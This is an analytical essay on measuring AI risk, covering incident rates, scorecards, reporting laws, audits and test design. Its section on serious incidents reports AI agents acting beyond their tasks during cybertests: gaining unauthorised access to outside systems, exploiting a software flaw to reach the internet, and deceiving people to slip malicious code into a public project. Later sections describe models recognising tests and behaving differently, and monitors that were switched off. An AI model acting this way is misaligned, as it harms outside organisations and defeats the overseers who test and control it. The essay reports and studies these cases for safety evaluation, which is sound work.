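Incident counts for AI products are hard to interpret without a measure of how much each product is used. In the titles of Incidents 1471 to 1592 in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT appears ten times and Claude once. If ChatGPT had twenty times as many users as Claude, it would have half as many of these incidents per user. Journalists may also be more likely to name a product that their readers know.

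The best denominator for an incident rate depends on the harm. Miles driven suit a robotaxi, while completed tasks may suit an agent that manages email. Counting users can mislead, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month has far less exposure than someone who talks to it for hours every night. AI companies have most of these figures but seldom publish them in enough detail to match with incidents.

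### The Chancellor Trap

If capable governments resolve AI failures before the public hears of them, they will have fewer recorded incidents even if they don't have fewer failures. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for signs of this in ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors had the final say but depended on ministers who controlled which documents reached them. Niu suggests that digital administration can similarly keep errors from becoming public controversies by handling them through internal procedures.

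The study takes incidents from the AI Incident Database. It measures administrative capacity mainly with the Online Service Index, the part of a United Nations digital government index that covers online public services. Niu compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same in that country, such as its legal system. The analysis also allows for a steady trend over the years and relates each year's incidents to the previous year's online services.

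| Outcome | Estimated effect of online services (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the database has any incident for that country and year | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| The same outcome, in a logistic model | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Number of incidents per million people, as a logarithm | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

The Online Service Index runs from 0 to 1. In the first estimate, when a country's index rises by 0.1, the chance that the database has any incident for that country the following year falls by about 10 percentage points. But the estimate uses only ten countries, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1 point, so the true effect could be zero.

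The second estimate is narrowly significant by the usual statistical test. The odds of a recorded incident fall by almost half when the index rises by 0.1. But this model can use only countries that had incidents in some years but not others, which left six of the ten. The third estimate is close to zero. Niu takes this as evidence that online services affect whether a failure becomes visible but not how many incidents appear after that.

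The results call for caution for reasons beyond the small sample. Niu describes the third model as covering cases where the database recorded an incident, but it has the same 80 observations as the first, so it may include years without recorded incidents. The United Nations updates its index only every two years, so a yearly analysis has to fill in the gaps. The AI Incident Database also partly reflects which countries its editors happened to research, and this may have changed from year to year in ways a steady trend doesn't capture.

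Niu cautions that the absence of recorded incidents in a country "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety", since it means only that no case became public enough to enter the database. Niu also accepts that the data can't rule out the more favourable explanation, that capable governments have fewer recorded failures because they prevent them.

Niu treats high capacity as a possible reason why harm is hard to see, whereas scorecards usually count it as evidence that harm is low. If Niu is right, when a country has excellent online services and no recorded incidents, the same administration may have produced both, so the clean record does little to confirm the country's high score.

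Capacity can also make records more complete. During the COVID-19 pandemic, better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their deaths. But a wrongful rejection by a benefits system doesn't have to be certified, as a death does. Analysts therefore have to find out how each kind of harm comes to light before they can judge whether capacity makes records of it more or less complete.

### Serious incidents at highly graded companies

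Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 company grades. That summer, both were involved in serious incidents in which AI agents acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found one set of incidents in its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a security challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of those runs and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

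To measure what the models could do, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Members of the public can't use the models in that form, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The agents also did not escape from the institute's test environment.

The UK AISI cybertest had a known number of runs, so it can be used to calculate incident rates, which incident databases can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The same people watched both models under broadly the same conditions, so this is better evidence of a difference between the two models than any count of news stories. An important weakness is that the runs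 weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Anthropic had disclosed other incidents a few days earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

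The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on its search, and a company that had never looked would have reported none of these cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and found three incidents. While preparing transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

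Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the first three cases. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. Nobody but Anthropic was likely to report these cases, so without its disclosure, a database built from news might never have included them.

OpenAI's incident was different because, as Axios notes, its agents got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation in which METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Software that monitors a model's reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running during the tests.

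The company grades could hardly have taken these cases into account, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Anthropic and UK AISI published their first accounts in July and August. At least two of Anthropic's four incidents had already happened by June, including one in January. A grader who relies on public information can credit a company with a clean record because its failures are not yet known.

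These incidents don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI are riskier than companies that have disclosed nothing. UK AISI publishes its findings, Anthropic searched its own records, and both companies let outside investigators examine transcripts. If another developer's agent had behaved the same way in an unmonitored test, there would be no incident to count. The penalty for misuse in the Global Index on Responsible AI can similarly fall more heavily on countries that publish more.

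Later experiments support that caution. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed models in simulated copies of the July test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

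Openness doesn't excuse the two companies either. A company's monitoring can fail even when its published policies are the best in the industry. The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that a company's rank shows its models will stay within their instructions.

### What mandatory reporting will change

Most public records of AI incidents still depend on somebody choosing to publish. New laws require developers to report certain failures to governments, but the individual reports usually aren't public.

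| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | From 2027, an annual summary with combined, anonymous information |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
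| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general requirement to publish individual reports |

SB 53 shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

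There are good reasons for confidentiality. A report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before the developer has fixed it, and companies may investigate more thoroughly if they don't expect their findings to appear in the press. But confidential reports help regulators far more than they help the people who make and read scorecards.

The laws also cover fewer events than the databases do. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July test in the United Kingdom would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived outsiders, not its developer. Most of the scams,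 false arrests and fabricated legal citations in the AI Incident Database would not qualify either.

More governments are likely to require incident reports. After the breach of the health department's website, Australia's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator that would require rapid reporting. A shared form would make reports from different countries easier to compare, and OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes one with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws.

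When a reporting law takes effect, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if harm does not. Suppose a developer has 20 reportable failures every year and discloses two in the year before the law and 15 in the year after. Its incident count rises more than sevenfold, although its systems are just as safe. A developer that the law doesn't cover will seem safer by comparison. The RAISE Act, for example, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

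Over several years, mandatory reports could still become a better outcome measure than news stories. Companies under the same law would have to use the same definition of an incident, and regulators could inspect company records to estimate how many failures went unreported. If regulators also collected hours of use, they could calculate incident rates.

An outside analyst could not use California's published summaries to test whether companies with better safety grades have fewer incidents, because the summaries will not identify the company in each report.

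## How could AI risk be measured independently of capacity?

A scorecard could measure AI risk independently of capacity by separately reporting which dangerous tasks a model can do, how much people use it, how often its safeguards fail when outsiders test them, and how much harm follows per unit of use. Budgets, staff, laws and published policies would earn no points. Government institutes and independent evaluators already collect some of this evidence, but they know far more about what models can do than about the harm that follows, and developers can often withhold the details.

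### The four parts

One way to measure a hazard is to test how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval, 2.8 to 7.9).

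Hazard results depend partly on the testers' skill. When the institute improved the tools and instructions it gave a leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, so a hurried test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The results also go out of date quickly. The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, and they have improved a lot since.

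On exposure, the institute found that more than one in three UK citizens had used AI for company or emotional support. This gives a rough idea of how many people a hazard such as emotional dependence could reach. But the figure doesn't show how often they did so or whose product they used, and companies seldom publish hours of use.

The institute's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers and recording how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. They needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The experts eventually succeeded against every system they tested, so every developer would have received the same mark if scored only on whether its safeguards can fail.

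These times are also a limited measure because they depend on who is attacking, and a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, so the same model may be much easier to jailbreak in other areas.

The safeguard tests seem to measure something other than ability. The UK AI Security Institute analysed results from a public competition to attack AI agents and found that a model's score on a graduate-level science exam accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). According to the institute, safeguard strength depended mostly on how much effort and money developers put into safeguards. Resources can therefore help, but a scorecard can credit the resulting protection without crediting the budget itself.

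Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, and they don't always rise when hazards do. The institute found that larger and more capable models were better at changing people's political opinions. It also surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and ran two randomised trials on how people use AI to research politics. The early results showed no increase in real-world belief in misinformation. A scorecard that counted persuasive ability as harm would have shown harm increasing. But these studies cover one kind of harm in one country, and they can't be used to attribute harm to a particular developer.

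Insurance claims, court records and surveys of victims could extend outcome measurement to lost money, injuries and wrongful decisions. Insurance claims cover only insured losses, and court records cover only disputes that somebody could afford to bring, often years later. Surveys can reach people who never complained, but a person whose loan application failed may not know that an AI system rejected it. These sources at least have different gaps from news reports, so a fraud that no newspaper covered might still appear in a bank's claims.

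A scorecard can still publish capacity next to the four parts, as context. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) do something similar for countries in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They assess how vulnerable a society is and how well it could cope and adapt, and they intend the result to complement tests of AI models. Even so, vulnerability is difficult to separate from coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing in response, which would have kept the two distinct, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

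### Four invented developers

A hypothetical scorecard for fraud shows how the parts combine. It assumes that people make 1,000 requests for help with fraud per million hours of use, whichever model they use, and that one person loses money each time a model gives competent help.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity score (staff, spending, published policies) | 90 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
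| Hazard: share of test frauds the model can carry out competently | 15% | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Exposure: hours of use in a year | 500 million | 100 million | 80 million | 10 million |
| Safeguards: share of fraud requests that get through in outside tests | 2% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Outcome: victims in a year | 1,500 | 100 | 320 | 20 |
| Outcome: victims per million hours | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Alder's users make 500,000 fraud requests a year. Its safeguards let through 2%, or 10,000, and its model handles 15% of those competently. That results in 1,500 victims a year, or three per million hours of use.

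The order by capacity is Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm. The order by harm per hour of use, from lowest to highest, is Birch, Elm, Alder, Cedar. The rank correlation between high capacity and a low rate of harm is exactly zero. Total harm gives a third order, with Elm lowest and Alder highest. A bank choosing a model for its staff would care most about the rate. A regulator with one team of inspectors might send them to Alder, because it accounts for three-quarters of the victims.

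Averaging the four parts would hide much of this. Rescaling each part so that the worst developer gets 0 and the best gets 100, with victims per million hours as the outcome, produces these averages:

| Developer | Hazard | Exposure | Safeguards | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 34 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Elm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Cedar | 76 | 86 | 77 | 0 | 60 |
| Alder | 0 | 0 | 97 | 33 | 33 |

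Cedar has the highest rate of harm, yet its average is nearly twice Alder's because it has a fairly weak model and fewer users. Elm comes second with the worst safeguards of the four, which don't matter much yet because its model is bad at fraud. But if Elm adopted a model as capable as Birch's and kept its current safeguards, its rate would rise from 2 to 40 victims per million hours. The average of 67 looks reassuring, but someone who saw the four results separately could warn Elm's customers in advance.

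### Gap measures

A gap measure compares safeguards with the hazard they are supposed to contain. Around the start of 2026, the sociologist Jason Hung suggested, as a preliminary idea, comparing a country's computing power with its safety-specific laws. Computing power would count against a country unless its laws kept up, whereas most readiness indices award points for both.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes a dataset that Hung has since published, which combines 11 sources on 227 countries. The dataset includes figures on computing power from the research group Epoch AI, on regulation from Stanford's AI Index, and on digital government from the World Bank. The AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI also use the World Bank data, so a gap index built from this dataset could share inputs with both.

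The gap between a country's computing power and its AI laws still depends on an input, the laws on paper. A parliament could close the gap by passing a law that nobody enforces, without changing how any model in the country behaves. The size of the gap also depends on how the scorecard's makers convert computing power and laws to a common scale. A country that scores 90 for computing power and 80 for law has the same 10-point gap as one that scores 10 for computing power and 0 for law.

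Subtracting a measure of laws from a measure of computing power causes the same problem as subtracting capacity in a risk formula. Countries with more computing power would tend to have larger gaps even if computing power and laws were unrelated.

A better gap measure would use test results for both hazard and safeguards. Multiplying each invented developer's hazard by its safeguard failure rate gives the share of fraud requests that end in competent help: 0.3% for Alder, 0.1% for Birch, 0.4% for Cedar and 0.2% for Elm. To lower its figure, a developer would have to make its safeguards work better or its model worse at fraud, rather than just publish a policy.

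A gap can also be measured in time. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. According to external data in the institute's report, freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones in late 2025. If banks needed a year to prepare for a new kind of fraud, even eight months' notice would leave them unprotected for four months.

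### Who pays, who chooses and who can redact

An evaluator that measures risk without using capacity scores can still depend on the developer it evaluates, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence about hazards and safeguards and decide who gets access to it.

The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, under terms that changed between reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small and its questions too coarse. For a later review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. But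 they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

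METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But it also means outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

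Access can nevertheless reveal things that a company's public documents don't. Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a doubling and a larger speed-up described as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A scorecard based on the public wording would have missed that disagreement.

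Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's permission, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for independence, including that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is evidence against the harshest version of Gyges's argument, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

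The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, so the two organizations' findings aren't entirely independent. *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's testing as government-led, which means developers don't choose their evaluator but may leave the institute open to political pressure.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator or the cases | Who can withhold details |
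|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute tests and surveys | Some hazards, exposure, safeguards and outcomes | The British government | The institute, often in partnership with companies | The institute, which doesn't compare named developers and keeps its riskiest tasks secret |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Hazards and safeguards | Donors | Anthropic | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it did |
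| Insurance claims | Outcomes | Insurers | Policyholders who claim | Insurers |
| Court records | Outcomes | Taxpayers and the parties | People who sue | The parties, by settling privately |
| Surveys of victims | Outcomes | Governments or research funders | Researchers, ideally by random sampling | The funder, unless the contract guarantees publication |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Compliance with the law | The developer | The developer | The developer, for reasons the law lists |

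### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois will be the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the requirement was dropped from both.

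From 2028 the audits will apply to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, a version of the bill from before the signing, gives the terms. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor receives all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

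The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The engrossed text allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

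Under these terms, a developer can't avoid an audit by withdrawing access, as it could under a voluntary arrangement. But it can still choose a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

The larger limitation for a risk scorecard is the scope of the audit. Under the engrossed text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Compliance includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. If Cedar's framework promised quarterly safeguard tests and Cedar ran them, it could pass every year even if its safeguards let through one in ten fraud requests.

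The law could still produce useful evidence on hazards and safeguards. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use outside parties to assess how well their protections work, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If those summaries included audited failure rates, scorecard makers could use the rates directly, but the engrossed text doesn't require that level of detail.

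### An audit for any scorecard

Readers can check a scorecard for circularity using its published methodology and a spreadsheet. They could, for example, check a hypothetical capacity score that gives equal weight to marks for staff, spending and published policies.

1. List every indicator, its weight and its original source. If an indicator is itself an index, list what goes into that index as well.
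2. Mark each source that also appears in any score with which somebody compares the scorecard. A rater who supplies grades to both counts as a shared source.
3. Recalculate both scores without the shared items and see how far the correlation falls.
4. Compare countries of similar wealth or models of similar general ability, or adjust for these with partial correlation. If the measure of wealth or ability is poor, some of its effect will remain.
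5. Test the scores against a held-out outcome. The tester should write down in advance the harm, the period, the measure of use and the result that would count as failure.
6. Look for ways a developer could raise its score by spending or publishing without changing any outcome.

The third step can also expose ordinary mistakes. Yu and colleagues adjust refusal rates for how common each kind of request is. For violence and extremism, their table lists 11.5 harmful requests answered per 1,000 queries, but their inputs give about 1.5. For sexual content, the table lists 1.2, but the inputs give about 9. Correcting both figures makes the rate for sexual content higher than the rate for violence and extremism, reversing the order in the table.

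The fifth step needs more than a few developers. Four developers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a score unrelated to harm would match the order of harm perfectly about 4% of the time. The invented capacity score is far from a perfect match, since it ranks Alder first even though Alder has the second-highest rate of harm.

Cedar shows why the sixth step matters. If it published new policies and its mark for policies rose from 20 to 80, its capacity score would rise from 50 to 70, level with Birch's, but it would still have 320 victims a year. To prevent such a rise, a scorecard maker could withhold the points until outside tests showed that fewer fraud requests got through.

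### Rare catastrophes and early warnings

Counting harm works for fraud, but nobody can count enough AI catastrophes to compare developers. The difficulty is partly mathematical. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives an approximate upper limit for p:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

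An agent that behaves well in 43 test runs could still fail in about 7% of later runs. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, all similar to real use. No such record is possible for a disaster that could happen only once.

Engineers often estimate the risk of rare accidents by testing the barriers that would all have to fail first. A dangerous action by an AI agent might have to get past the model's own training, a program that monitors it and a human reviewer. If each misses one dangerous action in 100, and they fail independently, all three will miss one in a million. Testers can measure each barrier's miss rate with a few thousand trials.

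The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If a single fault disables all three barriers once in every 1,000 dangerous actions, the true failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the estimate. Such faults can easily happen. For example, OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A scorecard that used barrier tests would therefore also need some trials of the whole system, with the protections set up exactly as in daily use.

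Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to work against people's control over them. Without agreement on which events would lead to loss of control, testers can't be sure that they have found all the barriers to it. The four-part design is therefore much better suited to common harms, and scorecards should list the risk of loss of control as unknown rather than give it a number.

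A related objection is that outcomes arrive too late. By the time Elm's victims appear in court records, Elm may have released two more models. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, can provide earlier information. METR (2026) gave an example from its own security in August. Attackers had stolen a key to its account for running public AI models, and two months later somebody probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, so a count of serious breaches would have excluded both events, but METR treated them as near misses and spent more on security.

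Some hazard tests also work as early warnings. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of these tests, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. At that time the institute had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to copy itself, so an outcome measure would have stayed at zero throughout.

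Process measures, such as how quickly a company fixes a reported jailbreak, can also change months before harm does. They belong in a scorecard if they describe something the developer does repeatedly and if earlier data link them to harm. Researchers could check, for example, whether developers that fix jailbreaks within a week later have fewer fraud victims per million hours. They can't run that check for catastrophes, so they have to justify a process measure by engineering judgement. A scorecard can then reasonably publish the measure as a warning sign, separately from the outcomes.

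### Tests that models can recognise

A model that behaves well only during tests would score well for safeguards and cause harm later. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for cases where a model reasoned about deliberately doing badly, and found none. In a few cases, however, models identified the situation as a test and acted differently. The institute accepts that its methods could miss deliberate underperformance, and it found such behaviour harder to detect on more difficult tasks.

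Developers can cause a similar problem without any deception by the model. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training made its models behave better in general or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. Publishing every question makes it easier to train models to pass the tests, but keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them.

Testers can partly address this by keeping some questions private, as the institute does with its science exams, and replacing them regularly. They can also compare test results with a random sample of real conversations, after removing personal details. If Birch's safeguards missed 1% of fraud requests in tests and 6% in real use, the difference would be worth publishing. This check requires access to the conversations, which testers can get only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. It also misses dangers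 too rare to appear in the sample.

### The cost of honest reporting

Developers that look for their own failures can score worse on outcome measures. In the invented scorecard, Elm has 20 victims a year. If it kept poor records and reported only two, its published rate would be 0.2 per million hours, the best of the four.

The other three parts make underreporting harder to hide. Elm's exposure, safeguards and hazard predict 20 victims, ten times as many as it reported. The mismatch gives a regulator a reason to inspect Elm's records, though it doesn't prove that Elm concealed anything, since its customers may ask for help with fraud less often than other people do. A regulator couldn't make this comparison if the scorecard only gave an average of the parts.

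Scorecard makers can also limit the count to harms that were searched for in the same way at every company. For fraud, banks could ask a random sample of victims whether the fraudster used AI and, where possible, identify which product. Scorecard makers would list separately any harms that a company found through its own unusually thorough search, and note how much it had searched. They could also give the company a separate grade for openness, provided that the grade didn't affect its reported rate of harm.

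Reports of near misses need more protection, because companies usually make them voluntarily. The engrossed text of the Illinois law keeps reports of critical safety incidents confidential, as California's law does, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymous totals. A regulator could still let an independent statistician calculate each company's rate of harm from the confidential reports.
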